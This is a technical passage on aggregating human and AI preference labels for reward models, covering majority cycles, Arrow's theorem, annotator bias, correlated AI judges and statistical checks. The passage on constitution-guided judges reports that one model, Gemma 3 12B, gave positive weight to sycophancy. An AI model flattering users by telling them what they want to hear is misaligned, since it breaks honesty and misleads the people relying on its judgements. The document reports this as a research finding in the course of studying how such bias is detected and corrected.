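Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles in a real benchmark. They treated metrics as voters and language models as candidates, using published results for 23 models on 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, accuracy ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5. Running time ranks Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, and output length ranks GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 above Qwen1.5. Majorities of two to one therefore favour GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 over GPT-4.

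They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many combinations of three metrics, this doesn't mean that a typical combination has a 90 per cent chance of a cycle. Across nearly 200,000 profiles, which used three to six metrics and three or more models, the majority relation was consistent 93.65 per cent of the time, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings of the same sizes.

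The majority order is consistent more often when the criteria are similar. It was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in only 80.84 per cent of profiles with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A developer who splits a judgement into several very different questions should therefore expect some cycles, and decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

#### Leaving the weighing free

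The case for letting annotators weigh the criteria themselves is that their priorities are part of what the developer wants to learn. If most people would give up a little accuracy for a much shorter answer, an instruction to put accuracy first hides that preference. Different priorities also make it less likely that all annotators will share the same bias. With only two criteria, majority preferences don't form a cycle if annotators differ only in how they weigh them.

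Anthropic took this approach for an early dataset, largely letting its annotators decide what helpfulness and harmfulness meant. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators had used their freedom in the harmlessness part of that dataset and in a second one, PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI and asked GPT-4o which response, if any, each principle favoured. There were three possible results for each pair of responses: the principles conflicted, none favoured either response, or all those that favoured a response favoured the same one.

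When principles conflict, the annotator has to choose between them. Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs of responses where the principles did not conflict. Annotators still chose against the principles 28.9 per cent of the time in the Anthropic dataset and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call these choices arbitrary.

That word may be too strong. The annotators never received this list of principles, and they may have cared about something missing from it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle implied. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against its own reading of the principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but this measures its consistency more than its judgement. The human figures still show that a preference label alone reveals little about the reason for it.

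Even when annotators weigh considerations freely, the developer has considerable influence because it chooses them. Buyl and colleagues point out that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting annotators. Annotators chosen this way can share the researchers' priorities without being told to follow them.

### Discussion among annotators

Annotators can also reach a common view by talking to each other. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* with Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue. After discussion, participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and agreement on the answer did not fully explain it.

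The usual explanation is that discussion helps people agree on what the choice is about, even if they still want different things. In the painkiller example, annotators might come to agree that the responses differ in how cautious they are but still disagree about how much caution is right. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy use computer simulations to argue that this explanation needs qualifying. It is also hard for a group with varied values to agree on a single dimension.

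In a labelling project, discussion can also make annotators' errors more correlated, because a confident participant can pass on a bias along with a useful distinction. A sensible compromise is to have annotators label on their own first, discuss the difficult cases, and then label again. The developer can then compare the two sets of labels to see whether discussion led annotators to a shared standard or just moved them towards the most forceful participant's opinion.

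### Biases that begin with the instructions

Instructions can introduce unintended biases. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading a few examples in the instructions. On average, 72.7 per cent of the examples shared one obvious word pattern, which also appeared in about 60 per cent of the workers' questions. In one dataset, roughly 36 per cent of the examples and 59 per cent of the collected questions began with "What is the name". The patterns became much less common when the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing examples.

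Those workers wrote text, whereas preference annotators compare it, but guidelines for comparisons usually include worked examples too. If the better response is the longer one in every example, annotators may well learn to reward length.

Even the layout of a task can change the labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and differed only in the arrangement and order of the questions. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent, and the share marking offensive language from 51.6 to 59.0 per cent. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions.

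Explicit instructions against a bias don't always remove it. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three other language models rank responses using that constitution as a guide. They also scored the responses on separate criteria, then fitted a weight to each criterion to predict the rankings.

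For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the fitted reward favoured behaviour the constitution discourages. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The same constitution therefore had different effects depending on which model applied it. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could correct this by penalising sycophancy directly. After training with the penalty, all three models' assessments of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The bias would have been much harder to find with a reward model that outputs only one score.

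### One AI judge for every label

Using a single language model to label everything is the extreme case of correlation. All the labels share one set of biases, so the effective number of annotators is one, however many labels there are. The model is also decisive on every pair.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority answer averages out only its random variation. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, using 12 versions of the task and running each version three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the median agreement between repeated runs was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when the same model received a different version of the task, and to 0.54 when models were compared with the human majority.

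The models were also more sensitive to the task's design than people were. Across versions of the task, the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets typically varied by 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for the annotators in the earlier human experiment. Across reasonable choices of model and task design, the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. A developer who tested only one version would see highly repeatable labels but not this variation.

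Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote of these three was right 68 per cent of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71 per cent.

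Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. Adding five open-weight judges to six stronger ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first benchmark. But the majority vote of the three-strong-model panel was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5, so the effective number shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a panel. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less accurate.

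Changing the prompt for the whole panel doesn't make the judges more independent. New wording or a different order of labels hardly changed the effective number of independent judges among Kohli's nine models, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9.

### Checks to build into the project

Shared biases are hard to find in finished labels because the annotators all lean the same way. The developer has to set up a comparison before collecting labels, and can do this in several ways.

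The developer can write two or more defensible versions of the guidelines, changing the order of the criteria or the worked examples, and randomly assign annotators to them, as Kern and colleagues did. Any systematic difference between the groups then comes from the instructions. Detecting a shift as small as 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,600 independent labels under each version, for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the majority order changes between versions, the result depends on the instructions, and more labels won't settle which version is right.

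Annotators in **separate pools**, with different suppliers and trainers and no contact, are less likely to pick up the same habits. If 50 annotators work in five pools of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each pool and none between pools, they are worth about 18 independent annotators, compared with 4.6 if the same correlation ran through the whole group. Comparing the pools' majority votes on the same responses can reveal a bias specific to one pool. It would miss a bias that nearly all annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, because that would show up in every pool.

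To measure annotators' liking for length, the developer can mix in pairs of responses that have the same content but different lengths. With the numbers from the first example, annotators would choose the longer response 77 per cent of the time. The developer can measure sensitivity to quality with pairs of equal length in which one response is better by a known amount. Here annotators would choose the better response 69 per cent of the time. On the normal scale those shares correspond to 0.75 and 0.5, so the bias is one and a half times as large as the difference in quality. The developer would then know before training that length can outweigh a real improvement of that size.

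For AI judges, a small set of trusted human labels serves the same purpose. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between a plain majority and more elaborate voting rules. The method chose the plain majority on all eight outside datasets they tried, so there it helped by confirming that they didn't need a more elaborate rule.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to check whether preferences drift during a session or as annotators see more distressing material. The analysis has to allow for changes in the prompts, the guidelines and the models that wrote the responses, since any of these could produce a similar trend. Putting the same known pairs early and late in a session makes the comparison easier, if annotators don't recognise them.

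Planted pairs can test only for biases that someone already suspects. Trusted labels have a related weakness, because people produce them too. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team has annotators use search engines to check facts and run code to check programs, which gives their trusted labels some support beyond opinion. Questions of tone or style have no such outside check, so a preference that the trusted annotators share with everyone else will look like the right answer.

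## Testing collected labels for cycles

Finished labels can reveal a majority cycle if annotators compared enough pairs of responses to the same prompt. They can't reveal a bias that annotators share. Counting cycles takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it's harder to tell whether a cycle comes from real disagreement between consistent annotators, from annotators who contradict themselves, or from too few votes.

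### Counting cyclic triples

The test covers one prompt at a time, because a cycle can't include responses to different prompts. It counts the votes for every pair of responses and draws an arrow from the winner to the loser. These arrows make up the majority relation.

If annotators compared every pair and no pair tied, the number of three-response cycles depends only on how many majority contests each response won. Write $w_i$ for the number of wins of response $i$. Then

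$$\text{cyclic triples} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{w_i}{2}$$

The first term is the number of ways to choose three responses. In any three that don't form a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. Response $i$ beats both others in $\binom{w_i}{2}$ triples, one for each pair of responses it beats. The sum therefore counts every triple without a cycle once, and subtracting it from the first term leaves the number of cyclic triples. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published this count in 1940.

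The four-response example from Liu and colleagues, in which three responses form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, works out like this:

| Response | Beats | Wins | Pairs of responses it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |

The four responses form four triples, and 4 − 3 leaves one cycle. Response 4 beats the other three, so it is also a Condorcet winner. Because a slate can have both a cycle and a winner, it's worth reporting both the number of cyclic triples and whether there is a winner. In a slate of nine responses, at most 30 of the 84 triples can be cyclic, and deciding every pair by coin toss would give 21 cyclic triples on average.

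The formula fails if any pair ties, but we can still test for cycles by repeatedly removing any response that no remaining response beats. If this removes every response, there is no cycle. If it stops early, each remaining response loses to another remaining one, so the remaining responses contain a cycle. This method catches the cycle of four described earlier, which a check of triples would miss.

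### Missing comparisons

A cycle requires a closed loop of compared pairs. The labels therefore cannot contain one if annotators compared only two responses per prompt, however many people labelled each pair, or if they compared every response only with one fixed baseline.

When a triple has labels for only two of its three pairs, whether it forms a cycle can depend on the missing label. A vote between A and C could complete a cycle if A beat B and B beat C, but not if B beat both or lost to both. A developer can therefore report a range. The lower figure counts only complete cycles, and the upper figure adds the triples that a missing vote could turn into cycles.

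Some ways of deriving preference labels rule out cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from the scores of comments in online discussions. If comment A came after comment B and still has a higher score, SHP-2 labels A as preferred. Because every label favors the comment with the higher score, the labels can't form a cycle if all the scores come from the same moment, regardless of what readers actually preferred.

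If different people judged each pair, the developer can still count majority cycles, but a cycle could come from differences between the groups of judges.

### How many votes a majority needs

If a population is evenly split on a pair of responses, the share of $m$ independent votes for either response has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. A majority share of $1/2 + d$ is therefore two standard errors from a tie once $m$ reaches $1/d^2$.

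| Majority share | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 10,000 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 60% | 100 |
| two thirds | 36 |
| 75% | 16 |

These are minimum figures. If 51 per cent of the population prefers A, a sample of 10,000 votes has only about an even chance of showing a lead that large. About 19,600 votes are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead.

A cycle is only as well supported as its narrowest majority. Two of the majorities in the cycle from Liu and colleagues are 51 per cent, so confirming it would take at least 10,000 votes on each of those pairs. Even the clearest possible cycle of three among consistent annotators has majorities of only two-thirds, so confirming it takes at least 36 votes on each pair.

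Most labelling projects fall far short of that. On an evenly split pair, three labels all agree a quarter of the time by chance, and five all agree one time in 16. A developer with three to five labels per pair can't confirm a cycle on any single prompt, but can still test whether the dataset as a whole contains more cycles than chance would produce.

### Comparing the whole dataset with chance

Clear preferences reduce the share of cyclic triples below the quarter that coin-flip labels would produce, but don't bring it to zero. Suppose the population's majority order is A, B, C, and each pair gets one label from a different person. If 84 per cent of people agree with the majority on each pair, 13 per cent of triples will be cyclic. If the A–B and B–C splits stay at 84 per cent but A has the larger lead over C that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, about 5 per cent of triples will be cyclic.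 Neither population has a majority cycle, so a raw rate of 5 or 10 per cent from single labels is not evidence of one.

A better benchmark is to simulate what noise around a single order would produce in the same dataset. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran this kind of test on seven language models, which chose repeatedly between pairs from sets of 50 items, such as jokes, cities or potential victims in a self-driving car dilemma. The researchers gave each item a Borda score. They then fitted a curve that turned the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, requiring only that a larger gap never made a win less likely. From this curve they simulated 1,000 datasets with the same number of choices per pair and compared them with the real dataset.

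The real choices were less consistent than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and holding the prompt wording and option order fixed didn't remove the excess inconsistency. But the test requires more than the absence of cycles. If 80 per cent of choices favour A over B and 70 per cent favour B over C, at least 80 per cent must favour A over C. If only 60 per cent do, that counts as a violation, even though the majority order is still A, B, C. To test for cycles specifically, a developer can keep the simulation and compare the number of cyclic triples in the real and simulated choices.

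### Resampling annotators

Chawla and colleagues simulate each choice independently. This is reasonable for repeated queries to one model but not for a human panel, because someone who labels hundreds of pairs brings the same tastes and habits to all of them.

An analyst can test a cycle by resampling annotators. From a panel of $m$ people, the analyst draws $m$ names at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of a person's labels each time their name comes up. The analyst then recomputes the majorities, records whether the cycle is still there, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The share of resamples that contain the cycle indicates how much it depends on who happened to be on the panel.

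Resampling individual labels can give a very different answer from resampling annotators. Suppose three AI judges hold the three rankings of the basic cycle, and a developer runs each judge 33 times and gets the same ranking every time. Each pair then has 99 labels and a two-thirds majority. If the developer resamples the labels on each pair, the cycle appears in about 99.9 per cent of resamples. If the developer resamples the judges, it appears in only 22 per cent, because all three have to be drawn. Resampling labels tests whether the same three judges would produce the cycle again, which they almost certainly would, while resampling judges tests whether another three like them would.

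With nine people, three holding each ranking, the cycle appears in 57 per cent of resampled panels. With 99 people, 33 holding each, it appears in about 99.9 per cent. So 99 people provide strong evidence of a cycle, whereas 99 runs of three judges only seemed to.

For a whole dataset, the developer can resample annotators in the same way and recompute the share of cyclic triples each time. The spread of the results is more useful than their average, because resampling itself adds some noise. With only three or five annotators, any figure from this method is rough.

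### A consistent order that is wrong

A sample can pass every test for cycles and still give the wrong majority order. In 2002, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman treated survey data from national elections in Germany, France and the United States as populations, and examined how often a sample's majority preferences would match those of the population it was drawn from.

In a small panel, a wrong order can be far more common than a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses under the Mallows model from earlier, in which each swap away from the reference ranking halves a ranking's probability. Two thirds of the population prefer the first response to the second, and two thirds prefer the second to the third. The panel reproduces the population's majority order 49 per cent of the time, produces a consistent but wrong order 48 per cent of the time, and produces a cycle 3 per cent of the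 time. It picks the best response 67 per cent of the time.

Finding no cycle in three labels per pair is therefore weak evidence that the majority order can be trusted. When resampling, it makes sense to record how often each order occurs as well as how often a cycle occurs.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

A single annotator who labels pairs separately can produce a cycle. Suppose all annotators have the same ranking in mind but mislabel each pair independently with probability $e$. One annotator's labels on three responses then form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$, or 16 per cent if $e$ is 20 per cent. Majority voting makes cycles rarer as annotators are added. At the same error rate, they occur 9 per cent of the time with three annotators, 5 per cent with five, and almost never with 101.

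If the population's own majorities form a cycle, larger panels show it more clearly. A developer with many labels per pair can test for this by drawing random panels of increasing size from the full panel. If the share of cyclic triples falls towards zero as the panels grow, the cycles were mostly noise.

A complete ranking can't contain a cycle, so when annotators submit one, the format hides their mistakes. To find them, the developer has to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 project costs $250.

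Two existing datasets contain inconsistent ratings. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms were essentially the same request in different words, yet in 16.7 per cent of cases a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points.

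The overall rate in PRISM is less clear. In the main analysis, 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs of similar items had differences of at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs did.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change majority labels. For each person in PluriHarms, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median ratio, counting those with high ratios as inconsistent, and simulated majority votes by panels of five, counting ratings above 50 as harmful.

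The majority label flipped for 17 prompts when panels were drawn from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn from the less consistent half. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6 per cent of majority labels, but it doesn't explain how this relates to the two counts. The figure may be their sum, since they add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If so, keeping only the consistent annotators flipped about 11 per cent.

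Some of those flips may have little to do with inconsistency. Prompts on one theme can differ widely in harmfulness, so an annotator who notices the differences will also have high variance. Any two halves of a panel would also disagree on some close cases, and splitting the annotators at random would show how many. Still, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others before counting votes would make the majority stricter as well as more consistent. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

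Repeated questions also can't identify annotators who interpret the task differently but consistently. The three annotators in the router example, who put different criteria first, would all pass this check.

### Measured rates

Researchers have found majority cycles in real elections and surveys, but not often. Van Deemen's 2014 review of 37 studies counted cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. The general rate may be lower, because researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle than one without. Cycles can occur in large electorates too. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 study, which Liu and colleagues cite, found one in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister.

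Figures for language models that act as judges usually measure how often one judge contradicts itself, rather than how often majority preferences form a cycle. Jahan and colleagues tested three models on long-form answers. They used only triples in which the judge's first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether it then chose C over A. If their rates count only these triples, a judge choosing at random would contradict itself in 50 per cent of them, rather than the 25 per cent expected across all triples.

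The rates can be converted into approximate shares of all triples. When a judge's choices are consistent, the first two choices form a chain only if the answer they share is the judge's middle choice, which happens a third of the time if the answers come in random order. The first two always form a chain when the choices are circular, so cycles make up a larger share of the tested triples than of all triples.

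| Judge | Published rate | Estimated share of all triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and report intransitive choices in 10.8 per cent of samples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7.6 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. They count choices as intransitive whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. This would include a tie between A and C, so the figures are hard to compare with those in the table. All five judges are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

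A single judge's contradictions can resemble disagreement between voters. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings fitted many models' choices better than one noisy ranking did. When comparing city populations, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between a ranking that put Denver third out of 50 and one that put it 41st. They also fitted a mixture to human votes on the self-driving car dilemmas and found three rankings, which accounted for 59, 26 and 15 per cent of the votes. If each ranking belonged to a separate group of people who never made mistakes, the largest group would be a majority and win every pair, so there would be no cycle despite the strong disagreement.

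None of these figures counts majority cycles among several people's labels for the same set of responses, so they don't show how common such cycles are in reward-model data. Many datasets have too few labels per pair of responses to provide that count. MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, has 160 prompts with six responses each, which makes 2,400 possible pairs and 3,200 triples. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, report 3,355 human judgements on 1,814 comparisons, only 961 of which have more than one judgement. If the judgements are spread at random, about 43 per cent of triples have a judgement on all three pairs, but only about 6 per cent have more than one on each pair.

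To estimate the cycle rate for a particular project, a developer could have the same annotators rank complete slates for a few hundred prompts. With 400 prompts, an observed cycle rate of 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The margin would be wider if the same few people ranked every slate, so the developer should calculate it by resampling annotators.

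## Finding which annotators decide the result

Labels can be free of cycles because annotators agree or because a few annotators decided most of the comparisons. Arrow's theorem shows that consistency and concentrated power are closely connected, but it applies to fewer labelling projects than people often assume. For most projects, counting labels is a better way to find out who decided the result.

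### Arrow's theorem for annotators

Suppose annotators rank three or more responses, and a developer wants a rule that turns any set of their rankings into one strict collective ranking. The developer also wants the rule to put A above B whenever every annotator does (unanimity), and to order A and B based only on how each annotator compares those two, regardless of where they put C (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the only rules with all these properties always copy the same annotator's ranking.

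Majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence, and no single annotator always decides the result, so it must fail to give an order for some profiles, such as the basic three-annotator cycle.

Mossel gives a short proof for rules that treat every pair of responses the same way. As in the derivation of Guilbaud's limit, each annotator answers three questions (A over B? B over C? C over A?) with + or −, and three equal answers mean a cycle. The rule combines the annotators' answers to each question into one collective answer.

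Suppose the rule depends on at least two annotators, 1 and 2. Then everyone except annotator 1 can answer the first question so that annotator 1 is pivotal, and everyone except annotator 2 can answer the second so that annotator 2 is pivotal. On the third question, annotator 1 gives the opposite of their own second answer, and everyone else gives the opposite of their own first answer. Each annotator then has at least one + and one −, so nobody's ranking is circular, whatever the two pivotal answers are. The third collective answer is fixed, so annotator 1 can make the first collective answer match it and annotator 2 can make the second match it, which produces a cycle.

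With majority voting among three annotators, the construction looks like this. The two pivotal answers, filled in last, are in brackets.

| Annotator | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−) | + | − | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| 2 | + | (−) | − | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| 3 | − | − | + | C ≻ B ≻ A |
| Majority | − | − | − | cycle |

A rule that never produces a cycle can therefore depend on only one annotator, and unanimity means the rule follows that annotator's preferences rather than reversing them.

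The argument requires only that one annotator can affect the result on one pair and a different annotator can affect the result on another. So it still holds if the developer uses a different rule for each pair, for example by sending factual comparisons to specialists. With four or more responses, the argument applies to every set of three, and the same annotator must decide the result in any sets that share a pair.

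### From a decisive coalition to one person

Textbooks usually prove the theorem with decisive coalitions, which takes longer but shows where the power goes.

The first step is to show that a coalition with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose a coalition gets A above B whenever its members want that and everyone else wants the opposite. Let the members rank A ≻ B ≻ C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The coalition gets A above B, and unanimity puts B above C, so the collective order must put A above C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, so the coalition is decisive for A over C. A similar profile, in which the members rank C first, shows that the coalition is decisive for C over B. Repeating these two arguments shows that it is decisive for every pair.

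The second step shrinks the coalition. Split a decisive coalition into two parts and give the annotators these rankings:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Second part | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Everyone else | C ≻ A ≻ B |

The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If the rule also ranks A above B, then it ranks A above C, which only the first part prefers. If it ranks B above A, it follows a preference that only the second part holds. Either way, one part gets the ranking it prefers on some pair when everyone else prefers the opposite, so by the first step it is decisive on every pair. The full panel is decisive by unanimity, so repeated splitting ends with a single decisive annotator. For a panel of 101, seven splits are enough.

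The table shows the rankings from the basic cycle. Under majority rule, any two of three annotators are decisive together, but neither has to be decisive alone, because majority rule doesn't return an order for these rankings.

### Why a reward model can avoid a dictator

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that any voting rule with Arrow's properties must give one person "all decision-making authority". The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that a reward model has a dictator, because fitted scores violate independence, which is one of those properties.

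Suppose three annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats B by 3 to 2, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons scores B at about 1.55, A at about 1.24 and C at zero. B scores higher than A because all five annotators preferred B to C, but only three preferred A to C. If the two annotators had ranked B ≻ A ≻ C instead, the fitted scores would have put A above B by 0.41. These two annotators prefer B to A in both cases, so the fitted order of A and B changes only because they moved C.

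A neural reward model departs further from independence. It uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt, so a label on one prompt can change the order of two responses to another.

When every annotator's comparisons count equally, exchanging all the labels of two annotators doesn't change the fit, so no annotator can be a dictator. If one annotator ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and a hundred rank the reverse, the fitted scores give C ≻ B ≻ A.

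Many other rules violate independence without letting any single voter decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) has an example with 23 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. Ordering the options by Borda score gives C, B, A. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first choices gives A, B, C. Accepting the largest majorities first and skipping any that would complete a cycle gives B, C, A. Three reasonable rules therefore produce three different winners from the same votes, which is a problem for a developer even though none of the rules makes one voter a dictator.

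The theorem applies when a developer reduces the annotators' preferences on each pair to one verdict before training. Unless those verdicts follow a single annotator, some profile of annotator preferences will make them circular, and the trained reward model will contradict at least one of them.

Mishra also points out that Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is weak, since a process in which two people had all the power would meet it. A reward model can therefore meet this condition and still reflect the views of very few annotators.

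### Rules that rarely produce cycles

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is bad, and 101 annotators ranking three responses can produce about 10 to the power 78 profiles. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of a rule that is fair to everyone and almost never produces a cycle. Gil Kalai showed in 2002 that no such rule exists within an important class. He assumed impartial culture, three options, independence, and a rule that is equally likely to favour either side of each pair. If a rule meeting these conditions produces a cycle with probability below ε, it differs from a dictatorship in at most a constant times ε of profiles.

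In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009) removed the requirement that each pair be balanced and extended the result to any number of options. The extension needs a second exception, because a rule can also avoid cycles by fixing some comparisons in advance. For example, a developer might always put refusals last and let the majority choose between the other two responses. This never produces a cycle, but it violates unanimity, since refusals stay last even if every annotator prefers them. With more responses, every rule that never produces a cycle sorts the responses into fixed tiers. A tier of two can use majority voting, but a tier of three or more needs a dictator.

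Mossel proved that for every distance ε from this family of rules there is a minimum chance of a cycle, δ, which doesn't depend on the number of annotators. His formula for three options was

$$\delta = e^{-C/\varepsilon^{21}}$$

which is extremely small for any useful ε. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved it to a constant times ε³ and showed that this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The constant is still tiny, so the theorem establishes that there is a trade-off but can't supply a figure for a real project.

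A calculation for majority voting gives a better sense of the sizes involved. In it, one annotator in a very large pool of m has extra votes, and preferences follow impartial culture.

| Extra votes for one annotator | Result agrees with them on a pair | Chance of a cycle among three responses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 8.8% |
| √m | 84% | 7.2% |
| 2√m | 98% | 1.8% |
| 3√m | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An annotator who gets their way 84 per cent of the time barely reduces the number of cycles. Cycles become rare only when that person's ranking almost always wins.

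Mossel's proof depends on each annotator's influence, meaning the chance that they are pivotal on a pair. If one annotator has noticeable influence on one pair and another annotator has it on a different pair, both are sometimes pivotal at once, and a cycle then follows by the short proof above. If nobody has much influence, cycles still occur, and majority voting produces the fewest among balanced rules of this kind. For a large pool under impartial culture, a balanced pair-by-pair rule therefore can't bring the cycle rate below 8.8 per cent unless someone has substantial influence.

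This is consistent with the earlier finding that large panels rarely produce cycles when the population has clear preferences. In that case the majority on each pair is almost certain beforehand, so majority voting behaves like a rule with fixed comparisons.

Koehler and Mossel extended the theorem to annotators who influence each other. In their pool-wide model with three responses, it holds whenever the strength of influence, β, is below 3/4. Influence this weak changes the probabilities of profiles only moderately, so anything that becomes vanishingly rare in the correlated pool would also be vanishingly rare in an independent one. A rule that avoided cycles in the correlated pool would therefore avoid them in the independent one too. Above 3/4 this argument fails, and plain majority voting almost never produces a cycle in a large pool, even though it has no dictator and no fixed comparisons.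 When each annotator influences only one partner, the theorem holds at every strength of influence.

For more than three responses, the theorem has been proved when β is below 1/(n − 1). It is conjectured to hold for weak enough influence on any network.

### How much one annotator matters

If a comparison gets only one label, that annotator decides it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models such a label as a random draw from the population's preferences, replaced by a coin toss when the annotator isn't paying attention. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and annotators pay attention 80 per cent of the time, the label will favour B on 42 per cent of such pairs.

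With a larger odd panel, an annotator is pivotal when the others split evenly. If each of the others independently prefers A with probability p, the chance of that is

$$\binom{m-1}{(m-1)/2}\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{(m-1)/2}$$

| Annotators | Even split (p = 50%) | 60–40 | 84–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | 38% | 35% | 11% |
| 9 | 27% | 23% | 2% |
| 101 | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |

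When annotators are evenly split on a pair, the chance that one annotator's vote decides the result falls only with the square root of the panel size, so an annotator on a panel of 101 is still about a sixth as likely to decide it as one on a panel of three. The chance falls much faster when most annotators agree. Individual annotators therefore have the most influence on disputed pairs with few labels, which is also where cycles tend to arise.

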